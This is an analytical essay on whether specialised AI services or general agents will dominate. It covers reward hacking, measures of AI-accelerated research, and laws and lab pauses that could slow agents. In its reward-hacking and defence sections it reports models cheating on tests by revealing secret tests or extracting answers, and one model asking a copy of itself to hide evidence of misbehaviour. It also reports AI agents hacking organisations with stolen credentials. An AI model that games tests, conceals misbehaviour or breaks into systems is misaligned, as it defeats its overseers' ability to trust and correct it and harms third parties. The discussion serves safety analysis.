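Suppose a lab can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all at one task, the model can practise the skills specific to that task 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 unrelated tasks, it can practise each task's specific skills only 100 times. But the habit of working out how the marker will judge the result, and then satisfying the marker, can help in all 10,000 attempts.

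Drexler's racing car was optimised for one race, whereas general agents are general partly because developers train them on many tasks. The feature those tasks most reliably share is that they are scored.

Such behaviour has already made one measurement unreliable. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

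In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes something similar in everyday use. He found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which was not always what the user wanted. He also said mission creep was common.

Drexler could correctly reply that these cases violate his conditions, because training that rewards a model for passing a test does not penalise it for how it passed. But those conditions are demanding. Suppose an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, an undetected cheat passes 95% of the time, and a detected cheat scores zero. Cheating then earns more reward on average unless the lab detects at least 58% of it. On a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the lab has to detect about 95%. Labs therefore need their best detection on the difficult tasks that teach a model the most, which are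 also the hardest to inspect.

Imperfect detection could make matters worse. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed. But METR warned that if later models seemed much better behaved, they might only have learned to avoid being caught. OpenAI had already reported incidents of the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

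None of this amounts to an open-ended maximiser. A model that cheats to pass a test is no longer doing its assigned task, but its goal may still end with the test. Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing about how long a system's goals last than about whether they match its assigned task. It is most convincing for a narrow service such as a translator, which is trained on only one kind of task.

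The greatest uncertainty is about longer training tasks. In 2019 Shah could think of only one concrete and somewhat plausible way to train a very long-term planner, which was to run powerful RL in an environment so complex that only such a planner would do well. Developers are moving in that direction as they train agents on longer jobs. Training on a week-long job rewards a model for planning a week ahead, but experiments so far do not show whether the model would also plan further ahead than that.

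## Measuring how far AI speeds up research on its successors

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they mainly speed up research on general agents, those agents could overtake specialised services sooner. If they also speed up the development of services, those services could fill the gaps that agents are supposed to exploit. Drexler expected this feedback to favour services, while Ngo expected it to favour general agents.

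### Improvement through services or through agents

Drexler described a feedback loop that runs through the tools of a whole field and involves no program that improves itself. In section 10 of his report, he expected people to move gradually from writing code to describing tasks and judging results.

In Section 11, Drexler also argued that developers would have an AI system capable of AI development before any dangerous agent existed. In the stories that worry people, an agent rewrites itself until it can seize power, so it must become good at AI development before it becomes good at everything else. Its developers would also have built weaker versions and learned how to use them. They would naturally use the system for ordinary projects, and Drexler saw no compelling reason to build it into an opaque agent.

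The claim about timing is convincing, but it does not show which approach would benefit. A lab with a fast AI developer could use it to fill gaps in specialised services or to build a general agent.

Ngo thought agents would gain more. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to make itself more capable, because being more capable helps with almost any goal. Services improve only as far as people direct them to, and people are cautious and slow. He also doubted that a system of task-specific modules would be close to the best structure for self-improvement, even if it was quicker to build at first.

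Shah conceded that the point about motivation made him expect faster self-improvement from agents, but he didn't think the effect was huge. He said people aren't cautious or slow about AI development while they believe it is safe, and they might treat the building blocks of services the same way. He saw no strong argument in either direction about structure.

So far, the way AI is used in AI research resembles what Drexler described. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people set the direction and AI systems help with the steps, and no agent is rewriting itself in pursuit of its own goal. But Drexler pictured a growing range of specialised tools, while the labs mostly use general models. The same model may write code, monitor a training run and answer a researcher's technical question.

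There is also a little evidence on whether dividing the work between agents helps. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 eight AI research problems. In one setup, one copy of the model planned the experiments and another wrote the code. In the other, a single agent did both. The results were statistically indistinguishable, but the single agent cost an average of $101 per run and the divided system cost $190, partly because it included monitors that checked messages between the two copies. The single agent was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in its scores, an error that separate checks might catch. This mildly supports Ngo's position on cost but not on quality. Since both setups used the same general model, the comparison doesn't show how specialised tools would have done.

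### A simple race

Suppose services cover 70% of tasks and gain 3 percentage points a year, while general agents cover 30% and gain 8. The agents start 40 points behind and close the gap by 5 points a year, so they catch up after 8 years. The result changes a great deal with who receives AI's help:

| Who gets a 50% faster rate | Services' yearly gain | Agents' yearly gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
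| Nobody | 3 points | 8 points | They meet after 8 years, at 94% |
| Agents only | 3 points | 12 points | They meet after 4.4 years, at 83% |
| Both | 4.5 points | 12 points | They meet after 5.3 years, at 94% |
| Services only | 4.5 points | 8 points | Services cover everything after 6.7 years, before agents catch up |

If AI speeds up research on agents and services equally, by a factor of 1.5, agents catch up sooner, but services cover the same share of tasks when they do. Only unequal help changes that share. If AI raised the services' rate of progress by just 15% and did nothing for agents, services would cover every task before agents caught up.

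The model leaves out several important factors, including a ceiling on progress and competition for computing power. The last few per cent of tasks are probably the hardest, so both rates should fall near the ceiling, and services would slow first because they start closer to it. Agents and services also need the same chips, so a lab that runs more experiments on agents may have to run fewer on services.

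The most serious omission is that many services run on the same general models as the agents. If half of every gain by agents also reaches services, services improve by 7 points a year instead of 3 and cover everything after about 4.3 years, when agents cover only 64%. On those assumptions agents never overtake services, although the services would depend on the agents' technology.

The model also treats AI's help as a single boost, whereas people who expect an intelligence explosion think the help will keep growing. For both services and agents, whether research speeds up without limit depends on how quickly it gets harder. For example, if the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes researchers 50% faster but takes 30% more work than the one before, the next two generations take 10.4 and 9.0 months. If each takes 60% more work instead, the next two take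 12.8 and 13.7 months, so progress slows down even though AI's help keeps growing.

### How often agents finish research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the success rate of the company's agents working without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they did well at answering technical questions (72%) and badly at building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models (29%). They did worst at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). TechRadar adds that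 agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such a change can raise the success rate a lot even if the model stays the same. Suppose researchers give agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, and the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn from experience that agents do better at monitoring and make it 80% of the tasks, the rate rises to 68%. Task choice could also bias the rate downward, because people tend to try harder tasks on better models.

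Success is also hard to judge. OpenAI's earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged the sessions and that the published rates exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome. If those sessions failed more often than the others, the rates are too high.

### Why a success rate is not a rate of progress

A hypothetical project needs 8 days of coding, 10 days of waiting for experiments and 2 days of deciding what to do next. Assume that agents can attempt all the coding, and that each success saves all the time the researcher would have spent on that task, while each failure saves none. At a 23% success rate, the coding takes 6.2 days and the whole project takes 18.2. At 46%, the coding takes 4.3 days and the project takes 16.3. Doubling the success rate makes the project only about 11% faster.

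That calculation ignores the time a researcher spends describing each task and checking the answer. If this takes a quarter as long as doing the task, delegating tasks at a 23% success rate wastes time, while at 46% it cuts the coding to 6.3 days. A higher success rate can therefore make a tool worth using while barely changing the pace of research.

Waiting is hard to avoid because experiments need scarce computers. OpenAI's September report describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits disappear. In August, OpenAI restricted work with its new Astra model, and the computation that the analysed experiments used on Astra fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computation went to other models, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI's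 supply of computers had also grown, so we can't attribute the whole rise to AI.

The report makes a similar point about labour. As agents take over the easy work, people spend more of their time on the tasks that agents do worst, and those tasks slow down everything else. In August, high-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers.

Measures of activity overstate progress even more than success rates do. By October, the average OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day, which the company's *When AI builds itself* calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

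Researchers' own estimates vary widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves in informal Slack polls as about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026, compared with 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

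One reason for the spread is that "productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim by Anthropic strictly. For a fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without AI. The paper describes a gain that large as very unlikely. An engineer who writes a script in 5 minutes instead of an hour is 12 times faster at writing that script, but may spend most of the day on other things.

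OpenAI asked 101 research staff a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's people or, separately, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The same reasoning for computing power gives a factor of about 1.4. These estimates rest on guesses about a trade that nobody had to make, but they are much more believable than 12.

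### Whether AI can choose the experiments

If computing power is the bottleneck, choosing better experiments matters more than writing code faster, because a well-chosen experiment saves the computing power that several bad ones would use. *TasteVal* measures this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight open-ended AI research problems, including choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts, and allowed each attempt 40 hours on one graphics processor. The tested model described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

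The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time for the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' scores have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

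In the 20-day project, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would cut the waiting from 10 days to 4.3. Adding the 46% success rate on coding would shorten the project to about 10.7 days, ignoring time for checking. Better choices of experiments would account for about 5.7 of the 9.3 days saved.

Real research would probably gain less, because in *TasteVal* a model can quickly see how good each attempt is, and few research problems allow that. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

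The quality of the final results, relative to the experts' results, also grew much more slowly than efficiency, doubling only about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but their final results have not improved to the same degree. Efficiency would matter most to a lab that wants to run its usual research on fewer chips, while the quality of the final result would matter more to one that needs a discovery nobody has made.

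Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so this is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than it seems. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to come up with something new.

A broader test supports the view that AI's judgement is uneven. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same fields later published. The proposals matched the human papers much more often on the problem than on the concrete approach. But the test measures agreement with what people chose to do, so a good idea that everyone missed would count as a failure.

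METR instead compared what people and agents spend to achieve the same speedup. Its test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%. METR gave six models up to that amount per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300 at most. The makers of those two models have since released much stronger ones, so the exact limit is out of date. The pattern of agents doing best on small, cheap improvements is more likely to last.

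OpenAI's account of its own recent models suggests this may be changing. Its researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later, some researchers developed ideas for the initial training in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

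### The pace of progress itself

The most direct way to measure acceleration is to check whether new models improve faster than they used to. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff tried to do this from inside the company over 11 weeks, using interviews with researchers and test scores for several unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio was 1.9 on a combined index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, so Anthropic's figure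 may partly reflect unusually low early scores.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

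If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. In that case, AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). METR's low and high figures for the pace give a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.1. This range makes the 50% boost in the race realistic for a leading lab and a twelvefold boost unrealistic.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones where AI is improving fastest.

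On OpenAI's version of a similar index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI gives for the trend since late 2024. During that period, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks doubled. The two trends cover different periods and the indexes may not match exactly, but the gap between 17% and 100% is a good reason not to treat either the pace of model improvement or success on research tasks as a proxy for the other.

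A much larger number comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. METR calculated in November that OpenAI's loss, averaged over the company's own code, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematical results.

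The sevenfold figure overstates AI's effect on research. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The earlier period was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 after almost three years, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from reasoning and other later training, which this measure does not capture. Some of the change may also come from the measurement, since the test text is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

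Earlier accelerations also had causes other than AI's help. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can speed up progress for years without any help from AI, and anyone who looks only at the scores could confuse its effect with that of AI's help.

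A shortage of computing power could still slow this down. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

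### Who receives the help

None of these measurements compares research on general models with research on specialised systems. The labs that report the largest gains build general models and use models that nobody else can buy. Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, accounted for much of the acceleration that METR measured. Companies developing specialised medical systems have to wait for the public versions, and most could not afford $2,400 of AI per researcher per day, the median at OpenAI in October. When Sonthalia and colleagues asked agents to build cheap specialised systems, most of the results were clearly worse than the model answering directly.

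AI's help is therefore more likely to be unequal than to raise both rates by half. If it raised the agents' rate by two-thirds and the services' rate by a fifth, agents would catch up after about 4.1 years instead of 8. But that calculation applies only to services built on separate technology. A service that runs on a general model gets most of the improvement when the lab releases the next version, so agents may be ahead of it for only a few months at a time.

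## Weighing the laws, company rules and safety concerns that could slow general agents

Services could also stay ahead if people choose to hold general agents back. Users' worries about reliability and liability already slow general agents somewhat, but only one product at a time. A law or an agreement among developers could slow every general agent at once.

### Time to build defences

Drexler's argument in section 32 of his report depends on powerful services arriving before any dangerous agent, and on people using them to make the world hard to attack. AI systems would first test attacks against defences in simulations biased in the attackers' favour. People would then deploy the defences that won by an ample margin and monitor anyone who might assemble a physical threat. A later agent could be superintelligent and still be unable to seize power, because a decisive advantage depends on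 what everyone else has.

The plan requires a period in which nobody opposes the preparation. Wei Dai objected that somebody hoping for a decisive lead would turn services into an agent as soon as possible, so agents and superintelligent services would arrive at nearly the same time.

Events so far favour Dai. The same general models underlie the best services and the best agents, and agents have already broken into computers before anything like Drexler's defences was in place. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. In July, OpenAI said its AI had hacked the start-up Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. None of these break-ins was an attempt to seize power, so strong defences might still arrive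 before such an attempt, but they would come after the first agents able to break into computers.

Shah suggested that, given a long enough delay, people could use services to build global systems that control new agents, much as governments control most people today. Ngo replied that this would require very powerful services and very good worldwide coordination, and he thought both unlikely. He added that if services spread without doing great harm, people would probably conclude that the warnings were wrong, and support for restraint would fall before the agents arrived.

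Shah guessed that the chance of something like this combination was "maybe something like 5%", but immediately added that he had made the number up and had no concrete idea of what should count as good coordination. The guess shows that he did not rule the possibility out, but it is no use in a calculation.

The political difficulty Ngo describes has not appeared yet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of US voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Some of those voters may have cared more about data centres than about dangerous agents.

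### Capable systems that are not general agents

Holding back from building general agents would be easier if other systems could give people most of what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes one such system, called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than to act in it or please anyone. Given a person's statement, it would try to explain why the person made it, allowing that the statement might be true, mistaken or a lie.

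A Scientist AI could help researchers directly and also act as a guard on other companies' agents. The guard would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if that chance is above a limit. The limit has to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. For example, a firm that wants at most a 1% chance of serious harm over 100,000 actions can allow an average risk of only about one in 10 million per action. Estimating such small risks reliably would be very difficult.

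A Scientist AI would have broad abilities but wouldn't act independently, so it would be a very broad AI service. Bengio could build one without anyone else's compliance, but it would keep general agents from overtaking services only if every developer able to build a comparable agent refrained, or at least accepted a Scientist AI as a guard on that agent. Outsiders would find a breach hard to notice, because a developer could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and having ordinary software carry out the answer. An inspector would therefore need to see how the company uses the model as well as the model itself.

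In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent about 200 times that amount on computation for training, research and internal use. Whether or not the idea is sound, Scientist AI would have to be far cheaper to develop than general agents to keep up with them on LawZero's budget.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed firmer limits in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He objects to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, but would allow systems with only one or two of these properties. He would accept a protein-structure predictor or a chatbot that answers difficult questions on any subject, but not an agent that could replace most office workers.

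To enforce this, Aguirre would cap the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations and to run it at 10^20 operations a second. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Every major developer and chipmaker would have to comply, and the United States and China would both have to enforce the caps.

At first, a breach of the training cap would be much easier to notice than misuse of a Scientist AI. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at full speed would reach the cap in about 116 days. A site that size draws well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide, and manufacturers could build chips that report their use or stop working without a valid licence.

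The cap would become harder to enforce as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, then after three years a developer would need only about 3,700 of those chips to do what once took 100,000. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would affect more harmless projects each time.

Aguirre's institute organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar now have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

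### Anthropic's delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he argued for slowing down, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

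Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The postponement is short because only one training run has to wait. Smaller-scale research continues, and the run can use whatever Anthropic's researchers discover in the meantime.

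Anthropic's staff transfers could matter more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in recent months the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, initial training and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to turn text predictors into agents, so losing people from that team could slow work on agents in particular.

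Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, to prevent AI from building its own successors with no human involvement.

Making a lab wait before it uses a new model delays research more the more that model would speed it up. If the new model would make researchers s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays research by w × (1 − 1/s) days, because work continues with the old model. A 60-day wait therefore delays research by 10 days if the new model would make it 20% faster, and by 30 days if it would double the speed.

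The delays add up over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made a separate calculation with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
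| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Both analyses depend on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For the longer-wait estimate, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

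A rough calculation gives a delay of similar length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and less if research continued with older models. Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate for making AI safe, and Lifland wants many years of slowdown for the same purpose. A delay of a few months would also do little to keep specialised services ahead of general agents, though it could matter if the two were nearly level.

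Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In its October filing to go public, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

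Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could help, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### OpenAI's pause and its proposed limits

In its best-known delay, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, including about unauthorised behaviour. The concern was mainly about a general agent exceeding its instructions, which a system that only transcribes speech can hardly do. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a successor.

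Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. The pause could have slowed research as well as release, but we can't estimate by how much without knowing how long it lasted or what the researchers did meanwhile. When OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August, its researchers mostly switched to other models.

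On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with its ability to monitor what its models do. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would let a careful company slow down without falling behind rivals.

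They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's loss at predicting text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right next token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A perplexity limit would be a poor way to slow general agents. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains contributed a lot to today's agents. A lab could stay within the agreed perplexity limit and still make its agents more capable with reinforcement learning, unless the agreement's other evaluations detected the improvement. OpenAI also left open who would enforce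 the limits.

All the voluntary measures are hard to enforce. After earlier temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions by individual companies. A report summarised by Fudan University likewise argues that if one lab pauses alone, it falls behind without making the world much safer. The report proposes a pause that would take effect only if leading labs in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped.

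### Bills before the US Congress

US law does not yet impose such limits on developers. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, but it is voluntary and relies mostly on measures such as safety audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

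| Proposal | Who would test models | What it would mainly slow |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Research, internal use and release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release, which would need prior approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Release of models that the government blocks |

The SAFE draft is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of research. It would let a government testing centre require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability would affect agents far more than systems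 that only give answers.

The law's main weakness is timing. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the time horizons of AI agents kept doubling every 129 days, as METR previously estimated, they would grow about 19-fold in that time. The law would then apply to very different agents from those it was written for.

Passing any of the bills will be difficult. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, where Democrats would be at least 11 short. AP reports that Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer so far.

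Developers' support may also be weaker than their public statements suggest. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers in October. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger because they would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. It would be useful to see which version Anthropic's lobbyists support when Congress votes.

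State laws already apply, but they mostly require disclosure. Tam explains in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws hardly slow careful developers, though they may embarrass careless ones.

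### Rules in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, but the Act allows developers to exceed it.

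The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it mainly slows release. It also regulates AI by use, with stricter requirements for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these. A small company selling a narrow hiring tool would have to meet those requirements, while the developer of a general agent that only writes software might not. In such fields, the Act could burden specialised services more than general agents.

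China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could build a general agent for its own use without the assessment or registration.

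Neither system would hold back research while American developers wait. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If only American companies waited and Chinese progress continued at the same rate, the delay would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. It would use up less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy.

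### Whether restraint favours services

In the hypothetical race between services and agents, agents caught up after 8 years, when services covered 94% and were 2 years from full coverage. Stopping all progress on agents for five months would only delay this to about 8.7 years, with services at 96%. A 15-month stop would let both reach full coverage at the same time, and a longer one would let services get there first.

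Even this assumes that services keep improving while agents do not. Delaying a general model also delays the services that run on it, so most of the laws, company rules and safety concerns of 2026 would slow both. Specialised systems would benefit if they are built on separate technology or if people can keep improving them with older general models.

A rule restricting what an AI may do without a person involved would favour services more clearly, because a service that answers questions or predicts a protein's structure could continue unchanged. Of the three bills, the SAFE draft comes closest to such a rule, with its provisions on human oversight and on liability for unintended actions. But the oversight provision concerns how companies develop AI, so an agent could still do a week of a customer's work without asking anyone, provided its developer was willing to pay for the damage from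 its mistakes.
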